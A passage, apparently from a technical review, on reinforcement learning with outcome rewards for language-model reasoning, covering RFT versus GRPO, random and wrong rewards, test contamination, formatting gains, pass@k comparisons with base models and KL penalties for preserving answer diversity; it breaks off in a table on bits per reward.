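RFT drew 192 attempts per problem from the starting model and trained on the correct ones. GRPO drew 19,200 attempts in total from the model as training changed it. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for RFT on each set of problems and only one for GRPO, so poor tuning of RFT probably doesn't explain GRPO's lead. He recorded his hypotheses before training and ran each combination with three random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, so differences between seeds show how much the results vary by chance.

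| Training problems | After RFT | After GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

The starting model scored 67.3% on the same 300 test problems. Chaudhry planned only the comparison on the curated set in advance, and GRPO had more attempts to learn from in that comparison (19,200) than RFT did (14,016). Chaudhry added the other two comparisons after seeing the results, but GRPO still led in those, where both methods had 19,200 attempts.

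Most of GRPO's gain came on hard problems, where training on the mixed set raised the share solved from the starting model's 29% to 58%. No version of RFT got above 30% on these problems. On easy problems, every trained model scored between 92% and 97%.

The choice of problems mattered less than the algorithm. Replacing the easy problem set with the mixed one added 3.7 points for RFT and 4.4 for GRPO, although the GRPO runs on the easy set varied too much between seeds for the 4.4-point gain to be reliable.

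Chaudhry had predicted that curation would close most of the gap between RFT and GRPO. GRPO learns only from problems with both right and wrong attempts, so if this selection explained its advantage, RFT should also improve when trained only on such problems. But RFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained on the curated set than on the mixed one. Curation made no detectable difference to GRPO, which already filtered its own data. By the end of training on the mixed set, 61–70% of its groups had identical rewards and contributed nothing.

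GRPO's responses were longer than RFT's and hit the length limit more often, and responses that hit the limit were counted as wrong. Even if every truncated RFT response were correct and every truncated GRPO response wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6 to 8 points. On a set of longer problems, the limit cut off 20–55% of GRPO's responses, too many for a fair comparison.

### Why do the two comparisons disagree?

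Xiong and colleagues found almost no gap, while Chaudhry found a large one. Their versions of RFT differ in how often they generate new attempts. Xiong and colleagues' version, RAFT, uses the current policy to generate new attempts at every iteration, on problems from a collection of about 860,000. Chaudhry's version generated attempts once and trained on the same set several times.

Chaudhry tested part of this explanation by running three rounds of RFT on the curated set, each using attempts from the latest model. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, recovering 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The extra rounds also added training steps, so the fresh attempts may not account for the whole gain.

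The remaining 70% has several possible causes. GRPO drew new attempts 300 times instead of three, used a higher learning rate, had more attempts to learn from and also learned from failures. Easy problems also dominated RFT's training data. In the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 correct attempts came from hard problems, and Chaudhry set no cap on the number kept per problem. A cap might have narrowed the gap, since GRPO gained most on hard problems.

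RFT barely improved on the starting model in this experiment, so GRPO's lead over RFT is about as large as GRPO's gain over the starting model. Chaudhry concludes that GRPO beat this version of RFT, not that it beats filtered fine-tuning in general. The experiment covers only one synthetic task and one 4-billion-parameter model.

### Learning from failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained some models only by rewarding correct attempts and others only by penalizing wrong ones, always sampling attempts from the current policy. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, penalizing wrong attempts alone gave about the same single-attempt accuracy as PPO and GRPO. It also kept much more variety in the model's attempts than rewarding correct ones alone did.

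The difference was larger with Qwen3-4B, which scores 94.5% on MATH in its "thinking" mode. Zhu and colleagues switched this mode off and tested whether training could restore the ability. Training on failures alone raised the score to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, while training on successes alone brought no improvement.

A model can learn correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose it gives three possible next tokens, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and picks A. If the attempt fails, the update lowers A's score and raises B's three times as much as C's, so most of the probability that A loses goes to B, the more likely alternative. If the attempt succeeds, the update raises A's score and lowers B's three times as much as C's, even if B would have led to another correct solution.

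Penalising failures should therefore work best when the model's alternatives are good. This may explain why Xiong and colleagues found it harmful to train on problems where every attempt failed, since the model's next-best answer to such a problem is probably wrong too. They used a weaker model than Zhu and colleagues did, but neither team tested this explanation. The kind of failure may also matter. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model learned much more from near misses than from random errors.

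Together, these experiments make it plausible that GRPO leads on the counting task partly because it also learns from failed attempts. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody has run RFT on that task with new attempts at every step.

### Random and wrong rewards

All these methods depend on a verifier that separates right answers from wrong ones. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens without one. The team, which is not the one behind GRPO, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and changed only the reward rule. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH.

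| An attempt earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 points |
| it matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| it matches a common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| a virtual coin lands heads | 21.4 points |
| it contains an answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Rewarding attempts by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. GRPO compares each attempt with its group, so with random rewards it penalises about as many correct attempts as it reinforces. This means that even if most of the rewarded attempts happened to be correct, that doesn't explain the gain.

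The gain from rewarding wrong answers is easier to explain. Many of these answers were close to the right ones, so the reasoning that led to them was mostly sound. An attempt also had to reach a definite answer to earn the reward.

Among other model families, OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and random or wrong rewards left Llama models about the same or made them worse. The effect on Qwen was also much weaker on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data was collected. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the others changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

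### Why would a coin toss help?

One explanation is that training reinforced the model's useful tendency to write Python code in its responses. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained code, though the model couldn't run it and generated the supposed output itself. These responses were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to about 96%.

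The team then prompted the models to write Python without any training, by starting each response with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% but lowered a Llama model's from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code can't be the whole explanation, because the gain on MATH-500 was just as large when the team rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python.

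According to *Spurious Rewards*, a random reward can strengthen a habit because of clipping. While a token's probability stays within the clipping range, random rewards raise and lower it equally often, and the updates cancel on average. Once the probability is outside the range, clipping blocks updates that would move it further away but allows those that would bring it back.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.85 and the clipping parameter ε is 0.2, so the clipping range runs from 0.68 to 1.02. With random rewards, clipping on average lowers a token's probability when it is above the range and raises it when it is below. This token's probability can fall below 0.68 but can't exceed 1.02, so only the upward effect applies. Clipping therefore tends to favour tokens that are already probable, which reinforces the model's existing behaviour. Without clipping, random rewards no longer produced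 a reliable gain, although some runs improved or got worse by chance.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), it argues that the clipping bias is too small to teach a model anything, and that random rewards have also helped some strong models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also tested models other than Qwen. It trained OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded the tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The prompt can apparently elicit useful behaviour that random updates then sometimes reinforce.

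### Had the model seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, which is that Qwen's training data contained the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released in 2025, after Qwen's training, neither model reproduced the missing text exactly for any problem.

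This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen many of the problems. If so, random rewards may help the model retrieve stored answers, an idea that *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also discusses.

Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained a model on 700 of each kind. Exact answers had many decimal places, so the researchers gave partial credit for close answers. Correct rewards raised the score steadily, and the trained model eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on 5-step problems and less on 10-step ones. Performance collapsed when the researchers rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones.

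Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. But the new problems, unlike those in MATH-500, were pure calculation, and the model was less sure of its tokens, often giving them probabilities near 0.5. Clipping sets limits of 0.4 and 0.6 for a token at 0.5. Because the token can reach both limits, clipping would favour it less. The clipping explanation therefore also predicts little gain on these problems. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

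Chaudhry's controls used another Qwen model on problems it could not have memorised. Correct rewards raised its accuracy from 67.3% to 78.7%, while random rewards lowered it to 47.7%. Chaudhry made only one update per batch, so the ratio stayed at 1 and clipping had no effect. The result therefore fits both explanations. It does show that GRPO's gain on this task depended on correct rewards, although each control was run only once.

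### Better reasoning or better formatting?

Chaudhry also ran a control that rewarded any complete response with a clearly stated answer, right or wrong. This training lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 63.7% when the model always picked its most probable token, but with random sampling accuracy rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than RFT achieved on any set of problems. GRPO with correct rewards reached 70–77%. Much of an apparent gain can therefore come from learning to finish and state an answer.

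Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, separated gains in formatting from gains in correctness by grading every response twice. The strict grade required a correct answer inside the tags or box specified by the training reward, while the lenient grade required only a correct answer. On one problem, the starting model got the correct answer, 7, but left out the tags, while the trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included them.

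Du, Tang and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to examine the internal activity of the model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. This second network breaks the activity into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers can often match a feature to something recognisable, such as a line break. They trained one autoencoder on all stages of the model's training so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout.

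Only about ten of the 12,288 features changed much. The ones that grew stronger responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and mathematical typesetting. Several that grew weaker responded to the objects and units in a problem. The researchers then added the features that had grown stronger to the starting model's activity, without training it.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Responses with tags or box |
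|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| With features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Adding the features reproduced the effect of training, and most of that effect was a change in formatting. The differences in lenient accuracy were within the margin of error.

Longer training had a larger effect. After another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy had risen from 30.0% to 40.8% and strict accuracy from 5.0% to 40.8%, so less than a third of the gain in strict accuracy came from more correct answers. Formatting also changed first, with about 86% of the growth in the stronger features complete within 50 steps. Short experiments on small models may therefore overstate how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from formatting.

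The study also found a group of features that the model needed for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model cut its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, but adding them to the starting model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. Some effects of training therefore seem harder to reproduce than a formatting habit. The researchers established these effects only at 1.5 billion parameters, and similar tests on larger models were inconclusive.

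### What makes a claimed gain credible?

A fair comparison needs a starting score that reflects what the model can already do. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse with the official chat format than without it, and that much of the apparent gain from training only made up this loss. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers and the official scores for the same models. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

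Du, Tang and colleagues ran this comparison:

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Starting model, with examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| After reinforcement learning, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |

Putting examples in the prompt raised scores on GSM8K almost as much as training did, but only about a third as much on MATH-500. GSM8K alone would therefore have been a poor test of whether training was worthwhile.

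Researchers should also train a copy of the model with a reward for format alone, and grade answers leniently. In Chaudhry's experiment, the format-only model scored 93.2% on GSM8K, compared with 92.7–93.3% for the models trained using GRPO with correct rewards. On the counting task, the two kinds of model were about 11 to 15 points apart. An early version of his answer checker rejected correct answers in bold type, so almost a quarter of the problems it labelled as hard were ones the model had answered correctly.

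Training with random rewards is another useful control, but only if the other settings, including clipping, stay the same. The test problems should be newer than the model or freshly generated, and the method should also work on a second model family. A fair comparison of two algorithms uses the same problems, a similar number of attempts and comparable tuning for both.

Small tests and single runs can produce large differences by chance. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of AIME's 30 questions correctly, its score on one try has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. With 500 questions, this falls to about 2. Averaging over many attempts removes much of the luck in the answers, but the score still depends on only 30 questions. Xiong and colleagues left AIME 2024 out of their comparison because the results were too noisy for every algorithm they tried.

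Accuracy also varies between training runs. Chaudhry's three GRPO runs on the easy set ended at 70.0%, 75.3% and 77.7%, so a researcher who did only one run could have reported a gain as small as 2.7 points or as large as 10.4. Even testing the same model on a different machine changed its accuracy by up to 2.3 points, not much less than the 3.2 points that RFT gained from its extra rounds.

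## Does outcome reward teach new abilities or make existing ones reliable?

If training raises a model's accuracy from 30% to 60%, the model may have learned to solve problems it previously couldn't, or it may only be solving problems more consistently that it used to solve occasionally. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, point out that the difference affects what developers should work on. If reinforcement learning only adds reliability, going beyond the base model's limits requires better pre-training and data, whereas better algorithms and more exploration are worth pursuing if it can teach new abilities.

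Reinforcement learning (RL) has taught new abilities in other fields. AlphaGo Zero began with random play and kept finding stronger strategies for Go. But a language model starts from a pre-trained distribution and learns from its own samples, so it may never try anything far from what it already does. Researchers test this by giving the base model and the RL-trained model many attempts at each problem and comparing their pass@k.

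### Base models catch up over many attempts

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues found that GRPO improved majority voting but not pass@k for one instruction-tuned model on two mathematics tests. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared many more models before and after training, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Most of the trained versions came from an open project that had applied GRPO with a reward for correct answers only. Both versions of each model received the same prompt, without worked examples, and made between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the test.

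The trained models were better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every mathematics test. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others:

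| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the test problems, where pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. Much of the later training therefore helped only on problems the model had trained on. The early losses were slight. In a comparison of six algorithms, pass@256 on the test problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to where it started, while pass@1 more than doubled. There is therefore stronger evidence that coverage fails to grow than that it shrinks.

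The same pattern holds for individual problems. One 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

Distillation had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions solved clearly more problems than its base model, however many attempts both made. Yue and colleagues conclude that a student model can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher, while reinforcement learning selects among those the model already has. They suspect that reinforcement learning is limited in this way because the number of possible responses is so large. An attempt that differs greatly from the base model's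 usual responses mostly turns into nonsense and receives no reward, so training rarely reinforces a new approach.

### What can hundreds of attempts show?

A model may be able to solve a problem even if it has failed many times. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 256 failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of about 1.2%. With enough attempts, though, any language model would eventually produce a correct solution by chance, because it gives every possible text some probability. "Solvable by the base model" therefore means little unless we also state the number of attempts.

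Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 5%. In 256 attempts, the base model has a 2.5% chance of solving it at least once, while the trained model is almost certain to. Strictly speaking, training has only made an existing solution more probable, but for anyone using the model, this amounts to a new ability.

Lucky guesses are another difficulty. A program that answered AIME questions with random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would have a 23% chance of getting any given question right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024 attempts. Guessing also favours the model with more varied answers, which is usually the base model.

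Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. The team also removed AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, and the trend remained. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by luck, showed it as well. Lucky guesses may inflate the scores at large k, but they don't seem to explain why the base models catch up. (A stricter version of pass@k counts an attempt only if its reasoning is correct too.)

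### Borrowing one token in 25

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They trained it with GRPO after removing training problems that duplicated any from AIME 2022 or 2023. The trained model led the base model by 9.5 points with one attempt and 4.6 points with 128 attempts, and the two tied at 256. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the base version was 1.5 points ahead at 256 attempts. These results support the earlier finding that the trained model's lead disappears, though the base model did not pull clearly ahead at either size.

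They then used a method called RL-Replace to find which of the trained model's choices produce its higher accuracy. At each position, the base and trained models each compute the most probable next token from the same unfinished text. If the two tokens agree, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they differ, the program inserts the trained model's token. The models disagreed at about 4% of positions, so the base model wrote about 96% of the text.

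With 16 attempts per problem, the base model averaged 10.0%, the trained model 19.3% and the hybrid 18.4%. The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). Because the base model continues from each borrowed token, a single one can change the rest of the response. The hybrid's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the base model and 6,504 for the trained model.

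Every hybrid response began with "Alright", the word the trained model usually starts with. The researchers tested how much effect this word has on its own, and whether the specific later tokens matter or help only by replacing random sampling with a fixed choice.

| How the response was generated | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
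| The same, with the base model's own most probable token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| RL-Replace, with the trained model's token wherever they disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |

One opening word recovered 35% of the gain. That figure is rough, because starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs. The later tokens added 5.2 points, mostly because of the specific tokens the trained model produced.

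Few of those choices look like reflection. The researchers examined 38 correct hybrid responses to problems the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of 9,099 changes to the text, 75% replaced ordinary words, often with a paraphrase, and under 3% introduced an opening word, "Wait" or the prefix "Re". Some of these did start a useful check. In one response, the base model had added 404 and 405 to get 809, and a borrowed "Wait" led it to check for double counting. But rules that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of positions more than halved the base model's accuracy. The trained model used the word 5.7 times per response on average, so the harm came from where the rules put it.

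An experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues counts against the simplest version of the reliability view, in which training only makes the base model's likely responses even more likely. They tested this with power sampling, which needs no training and draws whole responses with probability proportional to the fourth power of their probability under the base model. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from training for three pairs of models, and on AIME it brought no consistent improvement.

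The hybrid also kept more of the base model's variety. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the hybrid 9.7 and the trained model 3.2.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | RL-Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

At 256 attempts, the hybrid led the trained model by 6.1 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 11.0. Its lead over the base model was similar in size but could be due to chance. Mixing whole responses from the two models, with 92% from the trained one, gave only 61.5%. High accuracy and varied answers can therefore occur together, though the hybrid must run both models for every token. These results do not settle whether training creates solutions that the base model lacks, because the hybrid is a third policy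 and its successes cannot be attributed to either model alone.

### Why does a right-or-wrong reward narrow the answers?

Suppose a problem has two correct methods, A and B. A policy earns an expected reward of 1 whether it always uses A, always uses B, or mixes the two, so the objective gives no extra reward for keeping both.

When two methods, A and B, both solve a problem, chance can determine which one the policy comes to favor. If the policy uses each method 20% of the time and otherwise fails, a group of eight attempts may contain three that use A and one that uses B. GRPO gives every correct attempt in the group the same advantage, so A receives three times as much reinforcement and becomes more common in the next group. The reward doesn't restore an even split, because both methods score the same.

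When a policy starts out using one correct method more than another, training widens the gap even without luck in sampling. Suppose a policy uses correct method A in 30% of attempts, uses correct method B in 10% and fails in the rest, and each of these three options has one adjustable score. The policy gradient raises the score of each correct method in proportion to its current probability, so A's score at first rises three times as fast as B's. When the policy is right in 90% of attempts, it uses A in 80% and B in 10%. At 99%, the shares are about 95% and 4%, and 72% of groups of eight attempts contain no B. Those groups leave B's score unchanged but can still raise A's.

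A real model shares its parameters across problems and has no single score for each method. If method A works on more problems than method B, training can make the model use A even on problems where only B works. The model then loses its way of solving those problems, as well as some variety.

### Can a KL penalty preserve the rarer method?

Dymetman (2026) generalises the problem in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. If a task has at least two correct responses, infinitely many policies earn the maximum reward, because any distribution over the correct responses earns it. The filtered model is the one closest to the base model in KL divergence. It is the base model with its wrong responses removed (the distribution q from the expectation-maximisation reading of rejection sampling). In the example, the filtered model would use A 75% of the time and B 25%.

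A KL penalty can in principle select the filtered model. Training then maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the base model. If the policy could take any form at all, the best one would be

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every correct response has its probability multiplied by the same factor, so A stays three times as common as B. As β approaches zero, the wrong responses disappear and this distribution approaches the filtered model.

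The value of β needed depends on how often the base model succeeds. Dymetman calculates that a policy that is right 90% of the time requires a β of 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Developers have used far smaller values, such as 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1-Zero, and many have dropped the penalty.

A small β makes the protection very weak. With β at 0.04, the filtered model scores 0.963 on the penalised objective, while a policy that always uses A correctly scores 0.952, so keeping both methods scores higher as long as accuracy doesn't drop. But a policy that keeps the 3:1 mixture and is right only 98% of the time scores 0.948, so training would push the policy to drop B. With β at 0.001, even a mixture that is right 99.9% of the time would score lower than always using A correctly.

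Dymetman argues that such losses of accuracy are likely in practice. A language model can easily memorise one correct response by making a single token very probable at each position. To keep all the correct responses in their original proportions, it has to coordinate its probabilities at every point where the responses branch. If it can't do this exactly, a small β pushes it towards a few safe answers.

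The effect appears in a small example where each response has three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if its first and last tokens match. The base model is right about 35% of the time. The policy generates each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot check the third token against the first. Training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 when β was 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone when β was 0.1. A policy with the same limitation could have come much closer to the filtered model.

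Transformers can see everything they have written, so this restriction is more severe than any they face. But Dymetman found that a policy able to represent the filtered model also collapsed when training began directly with a small β, and that starting from a solution for a moderate β reduced the problem. He presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. One result from Yue and colleagues partly fits this prediction. Adding a KL penalty with β at 0.001 left pass@1 about the same as training without a penalty, but made pass@128 much lower. The theory explains why such a small penalty offers no protection, but not why it lowered pass@128.

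### Rewarding sets of answers and matching a target

One remedy is to make pass@k itself the reward, so that k attempts at a problem share a reward of 1 if at least one is correct. Suppose method A solves 60% of problems and method B solves the other 40%, and the policy can't predict which method will work. Always using A gives the best single-attempt accuracy, 60%, but a second attempt adds nothing. Choosing A 60% of the time and B 40% lowers pass@1 to 52% but raises pass@2 to 76%. A pass@2 reward would therefore train the policy to keep using both methods, whereas an ordinary reward would train it to abandon B.

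For a problem with success rate p, pass@k equals 1 − (1−p)^k, and a small increase in p raises it by k(1−p)^(k−1) times that increase. With k = 8, this weight is 6.9 at a success rate of 2%, 0.06 at 50% and less than a millionth at 90%. Training on a problem therefore almost stops once the model solves it half the time. This leaves more training for hard problems but gives the model little practice at being right on the first attempt. If both methods solve the same problem, any mixture of them still earns the maximum reward, so pass@k training weakens the pressure to settle on one method but does nothing to preserve the other.

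*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalises the idea by replacing the fixed reward with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and scoring a set of answers together. When it is uncertain which reward applies, the policy does best by giving different answers. The paper proves that the ordinary policy gradient and earlier objectives for sets of answers are special cases, and states that the method produces variety without reducing the expected reward.

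The other remedy makes the filtered model an explicit target. The usual KL divergence, KL(π ‖ filtered model), can't be used for this because it is infinite whenever the policy gives a wrong response any probability. The reversed form, KL(filtered model ‖ π), is finite and grows when the policy gives too little probability to any of the correct responses. Dymetman reports that Kruszewski and colleagues (2026) tried a range of measures between the two and found that those closer to the reversed form gave more variety but somewhat lower accuracy. He also cites Li and colleagues (2025), who replaced the usual KL penalty with the reversed form or a related measure and significantly improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

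When a policy is too simple to match its target, minimising the reversed divergence can leave it much less accurate than ordinary training would. In the three-token example, the policy that minimised this divergence was right only 39% of the time, while ordinary training brought the success rate close to 100%.

Rewarding variety alone can make a model worse, even when variety is part of the goal. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trained models to draw samples that match a stated probability distribution. A bonus for diversity alone increased the median error on the training targets from 0.48 before training to 0.66 after.

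### Evidence for new abilities

Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that much longer, carefully controlled training expands the range of problems a model can solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, note that ProRL's gains came on synthetic reasoning tasks on which the base models did badly. They also describe an experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025), *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, in which models trained with reinforcement learning could combine functions they already knew in new ways that the base model could not.

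To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", an agent with a search tool must first look up the director and then use that name in a second search. Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions. Half were "bridge" questions like this one, and half were comparisons that need two separate searches. They then measured PASS@(k,T), the share of questions solved at least once in k attempts with up to T rounds of search each.

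On 100 new bridge questions, the base model scored 36.3% with one attempt and the trained agent 33.5%. With 64 attempts and five rounds, the trained agent solved 81 questions and the base model 77. This reverses the usual pattern, in which the trained model leads at first and the base model catches up. A copy fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same 200 questions solved only 73. It also repeated itself more, using 14.7 different search sequences in 64 attempts, compared with 40.1 for the base model and 45.5 for the agent trained with GRPO.

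The difference of four questions could be due to chance. The trained agent answered five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model answered. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. On mathematics problems it had not practised, the agent gained three and lost three. However, comparison questions also split five to one, and combining them with the first set lowers that probability to about 4%. Zhai and colleagues describe the change as a shift of probability towards strategies the base model already used. Neither model benefited from more than about two rounds of search, so the trained agent had not learned to search in longer chains.

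Cai and colleagues obtained a larger effect by helping the model with problems it never solved, from which GRPO alone learns nothing. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. Make 256 attempts at every training problem to find those the model solves only rarely or not at all.
2. Fine-tune on 20 to 43 solutions that a teacher model has written for problems near that boundary.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that is hard for the model but still yields some correct attempts.

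After three rounds of training with the method, the average pass@256 of five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 rose by 9.8 points. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the base models left 538 problems unsolved. The models trained with the method solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

These results are weaker evidence for outcome rewards than they look. The new ideas may have come from the teacher's solutions, as in distillation, and the published comparison includes no model that received those solutions without reinforcement learning. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of R1 scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt, while DeepSeek's own 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model had scored 28.9%. Part of the gain may come from learning to finish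 and format an answer. Ordinary RLVR also had very different effects on different models. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the new method did, but lowered a Llama model's pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%.

### What pre-training has to leave undone

Nobody knows exactly what commercial models have seen in pre-training, so it is hard to say what counts as new for them. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this problem by training small models of 100 million parameters entirely on arithmetic word problems they generated themselves. They could set the number of operations in each problem and check every step of a solution. They counted an attempt as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

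The researchers pre-trained the models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with GRPO on problems of different lengths. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 improved but pass@128 did not, regardless of which problems were used for GRPO. This matches what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics and programming, both of which pre-training covers heavily.

The result changed when the models were trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally. Pass@128 then rose by up to 42%, with gains on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. Training on problems that were already familiar or far too hard did not have this effect. Outcome rewards thus extended the models' abilities when pre-training had left room for improvement and the training problems were hard but sometimes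 solvable.

The models also needed to have seen basic examples of a new kind of problem in pre-training. In another experiment, the researchers varied how much of the pre-training data came from a second kind of story, which appeared only in its simplest form, with two operations. When these examples made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning could not carry the models' skills over to longer problems of that kind. When they made up 1%, it could, even for problems with 20 operations. Many of the correct solutions to the longer problems had a structure unlike those the models had seen in the familiar kind of story.

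This may explain the conflicting results, though the evidence comes from very small models and a single family of arithmetic problems. Based on this, Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend training on problems that a model fails on one attempt but solves within many, and repeating the selection as the model improves. They also compared training methods using the same total compute. On the hardest problems, ordinary next-token training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, followed by reinforcement learning, beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

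## How much can one number say about a long solution?

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

bits. The rarer result carries more information because it is more surprising, but it also occurs less often.

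| Success rate | Bits in a success | Bits in a failure | Average bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
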